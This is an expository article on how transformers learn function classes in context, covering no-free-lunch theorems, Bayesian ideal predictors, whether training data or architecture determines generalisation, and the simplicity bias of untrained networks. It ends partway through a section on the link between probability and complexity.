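# Training on many function classes and the inductive bias of untrained networks

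## Function classes, in-context learning and inductive bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, and the network is useful to the extent that it also gives good outputs for new inputs. Networks usually do this when the new inputs resemble the training examples, and often fail when they do not. One proposed remedy is to train a network on many kinds of function, in the hope that it acquires a general way of learning. The outcome may also depend on the network's architecture, its arrangement of layers and connections, because an architecture can favour some functions over others even before training.

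For example, a researcher might train a model only on straight lines. Each training sequence lists points from one line, and the model must predict the height of the next point. If the researcher then gives the model points from a sine wave, will it predict a curve or a line through the middle of the wave?

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) studies a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention. (Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use attention to combine the items in their input; the linear version leaves out a nonlinear step.) The paper proves that training on random linear functions produces a model whose error on a nonlinear function is close to that of the best linear fit, provided the sequences are long in both training and testing. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and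 the target is sin(x), the best line has a slope of e^(−1/2), about 0.61. This line roughly follows the sine near zero, but at x = 3 it gives 1.8 where the sine is 0.14. For the faster wave sin(3x), the best slope drops to 0.03, and the model's answer is almost flat even when it is given extra points from the wave.

Ordinary transformers behave much the same way. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one small transformer on linear functions, another on quadratic functions and a third on functions computed by small neural networks, then tested each on the other two classes. Given enough examples, each transformer's error approached the error from fitting a function of its own training class to the same examples. The match included the spike in error that linear fitting is known to produce when the number of examples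 equals the number of input dimensions.

So a model trained on lines should fit a line to the wave. Researchers disagree about why, and about what would change it. Some think the model's behaviour follows its training data, so training on more kinds of function only adds to the functions it can select from. Others stress that the architecture itself also favours some functions over others. Still others expect training on a wide enough variety of functions to produce a general learner.

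### Why examples never settle a prediction

All three positions start from the fact that many rules can fit the same training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with objects that have three yes-or-no features. There are eight possible objects, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules for labelling each of them 0 or 1. If a learner has the correct labels for six objects, four rules fit those labels, one for each way of labelling the other two: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The same problem arises with bigger datasets. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 objects, so a million labels still leave 48,576 unlabelled, and 2^48,576 rules fit the data perfectly.

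The computer scientist Tom Mitchell pointed out in 1980 that a learner that admits every rule, and discards only those that the examples contradict, can never classify a new object, because the surviving rules split evenly on it. (Of the four rules above, two label the seventh object 1 and two label it 0.) The learner needs a bias, which Mitchell defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and Desjardins's 1995 framework for choosing biases). An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the same data. Examples include a preference for straight lines and a simplicity bias, which is a preference for functions that are simple by some stated measure. Some researchers attribute a simplicity bias to networks with random weights.

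Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some bias, but it does not identify a good one or explain where the bias comes from. A programmer can impose a bias by allowing only linear rules. A bias can also come from a network's architecture or from its earlier training on other functions.

In the eight-object case, whatever labels a learner gives the two unseen objects, both are right under one of the four remaining rules, one is right under two of them, and neither is right under the last. The learner's average error across these rules is one half, the same as for tossing a coin. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general version, the no-free-lunch theorem. It states that for any two learning algorithms, loosely speaking, the first does better on unseen inputs for as many target functions as the second does. This holds even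 if the first algorithm picks the candidate method that was most accurate on held-out data and the second picks the least accurate.

The equality in the no free lunch theorem depends on giving every conceivable function equal weight, so it does not follow that no algorithm is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since past labels then carry no information about future ones. A weaker claim holds without equal weights, namely that no algorithm working from data alone does well in every situation where some algorithm does well. Wolpert, the theorem's author, does not recommend equal weights either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he treats them as a device for proving results about other weightings, and says that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned"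 with the distribution of problems it is actually used on.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a preference for functions with short descriptions comes close to suiting everything worth learning, since it succeeds on all problems with structure, meaning problems whose data a computer could compress. Wolpert objects that arguments of this type assume a distribution over problems and then derive the advantage from that assumption. His objection seems correct, but less damaging than it sounds. If the problems people care about share a pattern, a bias towards that pattern will help with them, and whether they share one is an empirical question.

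The 1996 theorem covers only scoring in which an answer is either right or wrong, which matters for the experiments below. Under squared error, as Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper, algorithms differ in performance even with no assumption about the target. For example, if an unseen label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, guessing ½ gives a squared error of ¼ every time, whereas guessing 0 or 1 gives ½ on average. This gain comes from guessing cautiously, not from anything the learner has seen.

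### Learning a function from examples in the input

Language models made in-context learning familiar. In this kind of learning, a model infers a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. For example, a user types a few French words with their English translations, then another French word, and the model supplies the English. Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to tell whether a task is new to them. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this difficulty by generating functions and training models on them from scratch.

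A function class is a family of functions of one form, such as all linear functions of 20 inputs, and a task is one function from the class. To build a training sequence for the linear class, Garg and colleagues drew 20 random coefficients w from a standard normal distribution to define the task f(x) = w·x. They then drew random inputs, computed f for each, and arranged the results as x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …. The model had to predict each f(x) from x and the pairs before it. It was trained to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the true values, averaged over all positions. Each sequence used a newly drawn function, so remembering the function from one sequence did not help with the next.

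The model was a transformer with 9.5 million weights, in the style of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Garg and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps with 64 sequences per step, covering about 32 million functions in all. They started with shorter sequences and only five active inputs, then gradually raised the difficulty, which greatly sped up training.

They then tested it on linear functions it had not been trained on. The natural baseline is least squares, the textbook method of choosing the linear function with the smallest total squared error on the examples. With noise-free data, it recovers a function of 20 inputs exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Its error was also close to that of least squares with fewer examples, and much lower than that of averaging the nearest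 examples.

The model must have learned a procedure for fitting linear functions, because memorizing its training functions would not explain the result. Garg and colleagues calculated that choosing the closest of its 32 million training functions would still give an error of about 0.2. When they retrained the model on only 10,000 distinct functions, the closest match would have given an error of about 0.5, but the model's error stayed near its original level.

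Separate models did as well on harder classes. A model trained on decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests, had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program. Another, trained on functions from two-layer neural networks, had an error of 0.17, the same as a network of that design fitted to the examples.

Researchers still use this set-up. For example, *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) restates it formally for broad classes of nonlinear functions. The theory of the linear case is well advanced, while *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the extension to nonlinear classes as an active area of research.

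### New inputs, new tasks and new classes

The training mixture is the distribution from which training sequences are drawn. It determines which function classes appear, how often each appears, and how likely each task is within its class. The support of the mixture is the set of tasks with non-zero probability, or non-zero density when coefficients vary continuously. Test data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution, however mild or severe the change.

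A trained model can be tested on the same kind of functions with different inputs. When Garg and colleagues tripled the size of the inputs, the error of the model trained on linear functions rose from 0.0006 to 0.58 after 40 examples. Its error was much lower when the inputs all lay in a 10-dimensional subspace, or when the examples and the query came from different regions. Zhang and colleagues' formula for linear attention helps explain the sensitivity to scale. In one dimension, their trained model estimates the slope by averaging the products x·y over the examples and dividing by a constant, roughly the average of x² during training. Tripling the inputs multiplies the average product by nine but doesn't change the constant, so the estimated slope is nine times too steep. In their experiments, larger, nonlinear transformers were more robust, especially after training on inputs from varied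 distributions.

A model can also be tested on new functions from a class it was trained on. All the test functions in Garg and colleagues' main experiment were of this kind, and tripling their coefficients raised the error only to 0.028. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained transformers on lines f(x) = ax + b with a and b from a standard normal distribution, then widened the spread of a and b at test time. At three times the training spread, a 12-layer model had a squared error of 0.3, under 2 per cent of the error from always answering zero. At ten times the training spread, its error was 73.5, more than a third of the error from always answering zero. The outputs levelled off at what Naim and colleagues call "boundary values", near the largest and smallest values seen in training. Training on a wider range of lines moved these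 boundaries outward but made the model less precise on ordinary lines.

The hardest change to handle is a new function class. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on single sine and cosine waves of fixed frequencies and random heights. Given more than 30 examples, it had a squared error of about 0.00002 on new single waves of the same frequencies. On weighted sums of those waves, its error was about 0.05, compared with 0.16 for random guessing.

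The boundary between function classes depends partly on how they are described. The model that Garg and colleagues trained on two-layer networks also learned linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples, without being trained on them as such. The units in those networks pass positive values and turn negative ones into zero, so two units can reproduce a straight line exactly, one handling the positive side and the other the negative. Linear functions were therefore an extreme case of the training class. A test on a "new class" is informative only if the old class could not already express the new functions.

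### The best possible predictor for a training mixture

It helps to know what a perfect learner would do with a given mixture, since a network's behaviour can then be compared with it. Take a sequence of examples P and a new input x. Several functions may be compatible with P, and the mixture together with P gives each a probability. Let m be the average of f(x) under these probabilities. For any prediction a, the expected squared error equals (a − m)² plus a remainder that does not depend on a, so the best prediction is m. Statisticians call it the posterior mean: the probabilities before the data are the prior, those after the data the posterior. (Here the mixture serves as the prior. The phrase "prior over functions" has a separate use, for the probability that an architecture with random weights computes each function.)

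Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, write out the case of several function classes. If class i has share αᵢ of the mixture, and would produce the sequence P with probability density pᵢ(P), the best prediction is

β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … , with βᵢ = αᵢpᵢ(P) / (α₁p₁(P) + α₂p₂(P) + …),

where mᵢ is the best prediction for someone who knows that the function belongs to class i. The weights β shift towards the classes that explain the examples well. But each β contains α as a factor, so a class with α = 0 keeps a weight of zero whatever the examples are. The same goes for single tasks: a posterior probability is the prior probability times the fit to the data, rescaled, and zero times anything is zero.

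A mixture of two tasks is enough to show the effect. Let f(x) = wx, where w is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose each observed y has normally distributed noise with variance 1. The learner gets one observation, x = 1 and y = 2.

- Under w = +1 the observation misses the line by 1, which gives a likelihood proportional to e^(−1/2).
- Under w = −1 it misses by 3, which gives e^(−9/2).
- The ratio is e⁴, about 55 to 1, so w = +1 has a posterior probability of about 0.982 and w = −1 has 0.018.
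- The posterior mean slope is 0.982 − 0.018, or about 0.96.

Least squares, which does not use the mixture, fits a line through the point and gives a slope of 2. If the true slope is 2 and such observations keep coming, the posterior mean approaches 1 but never exceeds it, because the observations only strengthen the case for +1 over −1. If w instead comes from a standard normal distribution, which has wider support, the same observation gives a posterior mean of 1, five copies of it give 1.67, and the mean approaches 2 as more are added.

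In general, the posterior mean is a weighted average of functions in the support, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the support (with its limit points, when there are infinitely many tasks). In the example, the hull contains every slope from −1 to 1, but not slope 2. It includes slopes that the mixture never produces, such as 0, which is the posterior mean after an observation of y = 0. Any average of straight lines is a straight line, so even a perfect learner for a mixture of straight lines would fit a straight line to the sine wave.

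Trained transformers sometimes follow this ideal closely. Panwar and colleagues tested a larger version of the example, linear functions of 20 inputs whose coefficients are all +1 or −1. The coefficients implied by the transformer's predictions began to settle at +1 and −1 after somewhat more than ten examples, whereas least squares needs 20. They also found close agreement with the ideal predictor on several other classes, but departures from it when training covered many function classes. Good scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence that a transformer follows the ideal. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports transformers that matched the ideal predictor's error on the training distribution but diverged from its predictions when the tasks moved far enough from that distribution. The steep lines of Naim and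 colleagues are a similar case. A normal distribution gives every slope some density, so a perfect learner would recover any of those lines from two noise-free points, but the transformers did not.

The ideal prediction is also undefined for some sequences. Garg and colleagues trained on data without noise. In a noise-free mixture of lines, three points from a sine wave will normally have probability zero under every task, so the formula for the posterior becomes zero divided by zero. Such sequences never occur in training, so the network's outputs for them don't affect the training error. Those outputs must come from the architecture and from how training happened to set the weights.

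## The view that a network reflects only its training data

James Betker (2023) argued in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that a network's behaviour comes only from its training data. He had trained generative models at OpenAI for almost a year and found the training runs strikingly alike. He concluded that nearly any model with enough weights, trained for long enough on a given dataset, "converges to the same point". In his view, the architecture and training settings affect only how efficiently the model reaches that point, and names such as ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets rather than sets of weights.

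Betker's post contains no measurements, only his general impression and two comparisons of image generators. He wrote that convolutional networks produce the same images as transformers, and that models that generate an image piece by piece produce the same images as diffusion models, which start from noise and gradually remove it. All of these models did what training had rewarded, which was to produce images like those in the dataset. Two models that accurately reproduce the same distribution must produce similar images, however they were built. They could still differ on inputs unlike anything in the dataset, because matching the training data does not constrain them there.

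If Betker's claim holds for functions learned in context, different architectures trained on the same functions should make the same predictions, even on unfamiliar functions. Researchers can test this by changing the architecture and keeping the data fixed. A network's successes and failures should also depend on which functions were in its training mixture, and the experiments below mostly concern this second prediction.

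### Selecting between dense and sparse functions

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, asked what a transformer does after training on two function classes at once. They used the same design as Garg and colleagues, with 9.5 million weights, and trained it on about a billion sequences. In the main experiment, both classes were linear functions of 20 inputs. Dense functions had 20 random coefficients, while sparse functions had only two nonzero coefficients, in random positions. Each training sequence came entirely from one class, and no label indicated which.

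A learner can predict more accurately if it works out which class a function belongs to. Suppose it has 16 noise-free examples. A dense function has 20 unknown coefficients, so even the best possible predictor has an average error of 4/20, or 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1. A sparse function has only 190 possible positions for its two nonzero coefficients, and in principle three examples are enough to rule out every pair but the right one. A learner that treated the sparse function as dense would therefore have an error of 0.2 instead of zero.

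The transformer trained on an equal mixture of dense and sparse functions did about as well on each class as one trained only on that class. The transformers trained on a single class did poorly on the other. Changing the proportions of the mixture made little difference as long as both classes had a substantial share. Having to choose between the classes made predictions slightly worse, but this effect shrank as examples accumulated. Yadlowsky and colleagues found much the same for a mixture of dense linear functions and two-layer neural networks. Size mattered somewhat, since versions with 0.2 million and 1.2 million weights did clearly worse on the sparse functions.

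They then varied the number of nonzero coefficients. With about four, the mixed transformer's predictions fell between those of the two specialists. A perfect learner would have used only the dense class, because two coefficients cannot reproduce a function that has four, and a few noise-free examples are enough to rule out the sparse class. The mixed transformer's error stayed level with the specialists', but its intermediate predictions suggest that the network was blending two ways of predicting rather than strictly choosing between them.

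### Sums of trained functions and rare frequencies

A transformer that can blend two classes of linear function might also be able to combine classes that have less in common. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this with functions of a single input. They trained a transformer on sequences that each showed either a straight line or a wave, in equal proportions, and then tested it on a line and a wave added together.

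The transformer did well on lines and on waves but could not fit their sum. Its predictions were reasonable when the sum was mostly a line or mostly a wave, because a plain line or wave was then nearly right. When both contributed substantially, its predictions became erratic and bore little relation to the examples. A transformer trained only on lines at least came close to the line of best fit.

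The failure is less surprising given how the ideal predictor works. It averages the functions in its training mixture, and an average of a line and a wave is a sum of the two, so it could in principle output the right answer. But it outputs such an average only while the examples could come from either a line or a wave, and here a handful of examples rules out both.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested waves of unusual frequency. Their training frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than one in ten million fell below 0.01 or above 5, or at most about 100 of the billion training sequences. The transformers handled moderately rare frequencies but failed at the extremes. Even the extreme waves were in the support of the training mixture, so a perfect learner would have recovered them. Good coverage therefore requires many similar functions in training, not just a tiny probability of drawing one.

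The paper concludes that in-context learning in large sequence models may depend more on how well their training data cover the space of functions than on inductive biases that generalise by themselves. The experiments support the claim about coverage. They provide weaker evidence about inductive bias because every network tested was a transformer of the same basic design, so comparing them would not reveal a bias they all share.

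The erratic predictions are also a problem for Betker's view. The training mixture does not determine a particular answer for examples from the sum of a line and a wave, so the transformer's answers must have depended on something besides the data. A network does seem to need training data to become good at a class of functions, but this does not mean that the data determine everything the network does.

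### Fitting a familiar class to unfamiliar data

A network can fail on a new class in a more orderly way, by fitting the class it was trained on to the new examples. The transformers that Wang and colleagues trained on a single class did this. The best evidence is the spike in error, known as double descent, that the linear and quadratic ones showed at exactly 20 examples. Few methods would fail at precisely this point, though many could have similar errors after 100 examples. A linear function of 20 inputs has 20 coefficients, so exactly one such function passes through 20 points. If the true function is not linear, the linear function that hits every point often has very large coefficients, and its predictions elsewhere are far off. With more examples, no linear function can hit every point, and the errors begin to average out.

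Wang and colleagues also trained one transformer on all three classes, which were linear functions, quadratic functions and small networks with ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. They tested it on cubic functions, functions of square roots, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and small networks with sigmoid units, which respond more smoothly than ReLU units. On all four, its error was close to that of the best transformer trained on a single class, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks. On these tests, adding the other two classes to the training mixture gave the transformer only the ability to pick the right class. The sums are the strongest evidence of this, because the mixture contained both linear and quadratic functions and the transformer still did no better than the one trained only on ReLU networks.

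Wang and colleagues call this a low-test-error preference, meaning that the transformer uses whichever training class best fits the examples. The ideal predictor has the same preference, since its class weights grow with the fit to the examples. They derive a version for training data made up of several clusters of linear tasks. If clusters a and b start with weights πₐ and π_b, the ratio of their weights after the examples is

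(πₐ/π_b) · e^(A + B),

where A is positive if the test inputs look more like the inputs of cluster a, and B is positive if the functions of cluster a fit the examples better.

However, the theorem about B adds little support. One of its assumptions, as Wang and colleagues state it, requires the matrix xxᵀ to have no eigenvalue below 1 for any example x, but with two or more inputs that matrix always has an eigenvalue of 0. Their numerical check also uses the formula for the ideal predictor, not a trained network. The case for the preference therefore rests mainly on the three-class experiment and on a test that gave a language model sentences labelled with meaningless strings, which stood for sentiment, topic or location. The model increasingly followed the right criterion as the number of examples grew.

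Wang and colleagues trained transformers on up to a million different linear functions, but adding more functions did not improve performance on two new classes, quadratic functions and ReLU networks. More varied training data did help models handle new values of the property that was varied. In another experiment, the model had to compute a linear function, round the result, add a hidden offset and return the item at that position in a long list. Models trained on offsets from 100 to 200, or from 100 to 1,000, did badly on offsets above 3,000, but a model trained on offsets up to 2,000 did well on them. The wider range of offsets did not help when a quadratic function replaced the linear one.

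To find out whether large models have the same limits, Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They took 1,000 of the vectors Llama uses to represent words and sorted them into ten classes with a random linear rule. Llama's accuracy stayed close to chance, 10 per cent, even with hundreds of examples. It did far better when pairs recurred and it only had to copy an earlier answer. A small transformer trained on such rules could solve the task, so Wang and colleagues attribute Llama's failure to the task's unfamiliarity rather than its difficulty.

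That comparison was not quite fair, because only 30 of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama's vectors affected the class, whereas the small transformer's vectors had 20 coordinates in all. The task was also strange for a language model, since Llama in effect received a list of random words with arbitrary labels, and the rule connecting them depended on numbers inside the model that no text refers to. The result fits the view that networks learn only what their training covers, but it is weak evidence about functions written out in ordinary numbers.

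### Language models after 2024

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 tested a narrow version of the question. Their mixtures held only two or three function classes, and their networks were tiny by current standards. Later work, including *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), found conditions under which small transformers succeed on tasks outside their training distribution. It was also unclear whether the findings applied to language models, which read numbers as text. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version of their transformer that received numbers as discrete symbols, but could not get its training error to fall much.

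Recent language models can learn at least some functions from written numbers. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on random functions of one to four inputs, drawn from probability distributions over functions called Gaussian processes. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at nearby inputs agree, and so whether the functions are smooth or jagged. Given up to 49 noisy examples of a function, the models had to predict its output for a new input. Their errors fell with more examples and generally approached those of a statistical method that used the correct kernel, which are roughly the lowest possible.

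The fall in error with more examples is better evidence of learning than the comparison with a method that copies the output of the nearest example. The errors were well below that method's, but it was a weak baseline. Under the settings that Akata and colleagues give for the experiment, the noise had the same variance as the function itself, and a copied output includes noise, so a model that always answered zero would have done at least as well as the copying method.

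These functions may not be new to language models. Wang and colleagues point out that the models may have trained on statistical data containing all sorts of functions, and noisy, fairly smooth series of numbers are common in text. This makes it hard to use language models to refute the view that a network reflects only its training data, because defenders of that view can attribute any success to something in the training text.

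Akata and colleagues avoided part of this problem by adding training data. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Qwen model on very smooth functions, the kind its predictions had matched least. Its errors on new functions of that kind fell, and its predictions came to look more like those of a learner that expects smoothness, which fits the data view. But the training method mattered too. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers, its predictions for jagged functions tended to get worse. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for predictions close to the truth, its predictions improved for both kinds. Both methods used the same smooth training functions, so something besides the data affected the predictions for jagged ones. Betker could reply that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not "enough" training for the models to converge.

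Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tables of labelled examples and asked it to classify further rows in one pass, without tools. They first checked whether the model had memorised well-known datasets by removing every example of one class from the prompt and then asking about rows of that class. A model that learns only from the prompt could not produce the missing label, but Claude supplied it with almost perfect accuracy for two famous datasets, one of iris flowers and one of breast tumours. The main tests excluded the datasets that Claude appeared to have memorised.

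Claude did well on data with two columns of numbers. On 20 artificial patterns, including spirals and checkerboards, its answers agreed with those of a standard distance-based method at 91.6 per cent of the test points. This method treats nearby points alike, so it can trace a boundary of almost any shape if the examples are dense enough. Claude's behaviour looks more like a general-purpose rule, though a limited one, than a choice of one function class from a training mixture.

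The rule broke down as the number of columns grew. With 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than if it had always named the most common class. Garnelo and Czarnecki showed that this could happen even when the extra columns added no new information. They rewrote two-column data as 4, 8 and eventually 64 columns, each a weighted sum of the original two. Claude's accuracy dropped rapidly, while eight conventional methods held steady or improved. Claude could still read the tables, since it found and copied the answer when one of up to 60 columns contained it. It also failed with many columns on a noise-free dataset that a linear rule classifies perfectly.

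The tiny transformer of Garg and colleagues, by contrast, learned to fit linear functions of 20 inputs almost exactly, because it was trained on millions of them. Claude is far larger and was trained on far more data, but that data presumably included few long tables of this type with a linear rule to infer. (The tasks are not identical, since Garg and colleagues asked for a number and Garnelo and Czarnecki for a class.) If a lack of practice is the problem, further training should fix it. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a language model given further training on prediction tasks with many examples. Its accuracy on unfamiliar tables came within about 2 per cent of that of random forests, a strong conventional method, and with many examples it beat OpenAI's GPT-5-mini by about 15 per cent on average. This is probably the best evidence from language models that the coverage of the training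 data matters more than the size of the model.

Other tests cast doubt on the idea that a model reliably picks the best function it has learned. In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 problems that require a textbook formula, such as predicting when a cooling object will reach a given temperature. They posed each problem first with no examples and then with ten examples calculated with the same formula. A preference for functions with low test error should favour the formula more strongly when the examples are included, because the formula reproduces them exactly.

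In all five sciences tested, the examples made GPT-5.2 less likely to use the formula and more likely to estimate an answer from the examples. In economics, its accuracy fell from 88.3 to 72.7 per cent. In one problem, it derived the correct market output but then interpolated between the two nearest examples instead of calculating the benefit to consumers. It got 1,544.8, and the correct answer was 1,481.5. In geoscience, where the model had often misapplied the formulas, accuracy rose from 55.3 to 68.7 per cent. Three other language models also lost accuracy in economics and gained it in geoscience.

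Jang and colleagues explain these results as a competition between recalling a formula and fitting the examples, but this can be only a partial explanation. Even with examples, GPT-5.2 relied on the formula in about 80 per cent of the economics problems, and it made more mistakes when it did. By their counts, these mistakes account for roughly half of the loss. The classification also depends on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it arrived at an answer. Still, the model sometimes used something worse even though it had the right function from training and ten examples that confirmed it.

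Language models have generally done poorly on tests with unfamiliar rules. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and asked models to work out the new ones from examples. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights improved from 19 per cent without examples to 34.7 per cent with 64, while a version specialised in mathematics finished barely above its starting score. One explanation is that more practice with ordinary arithmetic makes a changed arithmetic harder to learn, which would again be an effect of training data. In *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues wrote problems that depend on new information in the prompt, such as the laws of an invented country. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. Models did worst in the category that includes discovering laws from experimental data, averaging 11.8 per cent, although some failures came from overlooking parts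 of a long prompt.

Recovering an exact equation from data is even harder than predicting its values. The LLM-SRBench benchmark has 239 such problems, designed so that a model cannot solve them by recalling a famous formula. The methods compared in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) found the correct equation in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

Progress has been much faster on visual puzzles. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) describes several tests of inductive reasoning, including the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In ARC, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in a contest on the second version of the test rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. The third version puts systems in small interactive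 worlds without telling them the rules or the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), and Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with a special set-up.

These systems do more than read a list of examples once. GPT-6 Astra could keep notes as it worked, and Faisal attributes the year's gains partly to systems that adapt themselves during the test. The scores are therefore compatible with Claude's failure on wide tables, where it had a single pass and no tools. But they are evidence against the idea that a trained model can only select a rule from its training data. The puzzles may only be new combinations of ingredients that are common in training data, such as symmetry and counting, as a defender of the data view could argue. But the small transformers could not combine familiar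 ingredients, in their case a line and a wave.

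## The view that architecture favours simple functions before any training

The architecture may have influenced the erratic answers that Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformer gave for the sum of a line and a wave. Researchers can isolate an architecture's effect by studying untrained networks. A network with random weights computes some function, so researchers can draw new weights many times and see which functions come up often.

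The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that an architecture with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. As a formula,

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ,

where θ stands for all the weights, p(θ) is the distribution they come from, and N(θ) is the function the network computes with those weights. The bracket equals 1 if that function is f and 0 otherwise. Because the formula includes p(θ), P(f) depends on how the researcher draws the weights as well as on the architecture.

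P(f) could matter for trained networks too. Training usually starts from random weights and searches for weights that fit the data. If far more weight settings produce one fitting function than another, the search seems more likely to end at the first. Researchers disagree about how closely training follows P(f). Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that this depends on the size of the training set.

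### Functions of seven yes-or-no inputs

The most exact results concern Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Seven inputs can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so a string of 128 bits describes each function completely. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

If a coin toss decides the output for each pattern, all of these functions are equally likely, including the one that always outputs 0. Each has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. More than 99 per cent of them output 1 on between 48 and 80 of the patterns. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, knowing some of the chosen function's outputs does not help to predict the rest.

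*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) calculates the corresponding probabilities for a perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Many perceptrons also add a constant, called a threshold term, to the total, but this one does not. The weights can come from any distribution that is symmetric around zero for each weight, such as a normal distribution centred on zero.

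Let T be the number of patterns on which the perceptron outputs 1. The theorem states that T is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 127. Only the constant function has T = 0, so its probability is 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent. This is 2¹²¹ times its probability under the uniform draw.

The proof splits each weight into a size and a sign. For fixed sizes, all 128 combinations of signs are equally likely, so it is enough to show that each combination gives a different T. Each combination is determined by N, the set of inputs with negative weights. If the digits at the positions in N are flipped in each input pattern, the perceptron's total is the sum of the sizes at the positions that now hold a 1, minus the sum of the sizes in N. T is therefore the number of sets of inputs whose sizes add up to more than those in N. With probability 1, no two sets have the same sum, so each choice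 of N gives a different T.

For example, two inputs whose weights have sizes 3 and 1 give four possible sets, with sums of 0, 1, 3 and 4. If both weights are negative, their sizes add up to 4 and no set has a larger sum, so T = 0. If only the weight of size 3 is negative, T = 1. If only the weight of size 1 is negative, T = 2, and if neither is, T = 3.

An uneven prior like this makes prediction possible. Suppose a perceptron with seven independent weights from the same distribution has output 0 on every input pattern tested, and only 0000001 remains untested. Two functions fit these outputs: the constant function, which has probability 1/128, and the function that outputs 1 only on the untested pattern. The latter is one of seven functions with T = 1, one for each of the perceptron's seven inputs. These share a probability of 1/128 equally, so each has probability 1/896. The odds are therefore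 7 to 1 that the last output is 0. Under the uniform draw, they would be even.

The factor of 2¹²¹ somewhat overstates the perceptron's bias, because a perceptron cannot compute most Boolean functions. Even with a threshold term, it can compute at most 2⁴⁹ functions of seven inputs. But it is also biased among the functions it can compute, since the constant function alone is as probable as all the functions with T = 64 combined.

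A function can be simple without having a very high or low T. The function that copies the first input, for example, has T = 64. When Mingard and colleagues sampled perceptrons with random weights, the seven most common functions with T = 64 were the ones that copy a single input. The perceptron therefore favoured simple functions even among those with the same T.

The theorem also depends on writing the inputs as 0 and 1. If they are −1 and 1 instead, every pattern has an opposite that reverses the sign of the total, so the perceptron outputs 1 on exactly half of the patterns. The probability of the constant function therefore falls from 1/128 to zero. Mingard and colleagues regard this as a peculiarity of perceptrons without a threshold term, and found that the usual bias returned when they added a large enough threshold term or more layers. They also proved that in very wide ReLU networks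 without threshold terms, each extra layer makes the outputs more lopsided on average, towards either 0s or 1s.

### The link between probability and complexity

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, proposed a more general rule:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that outputs f's string of 0s and 1s. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The rule implies that a complicated function cannot have a high probability.

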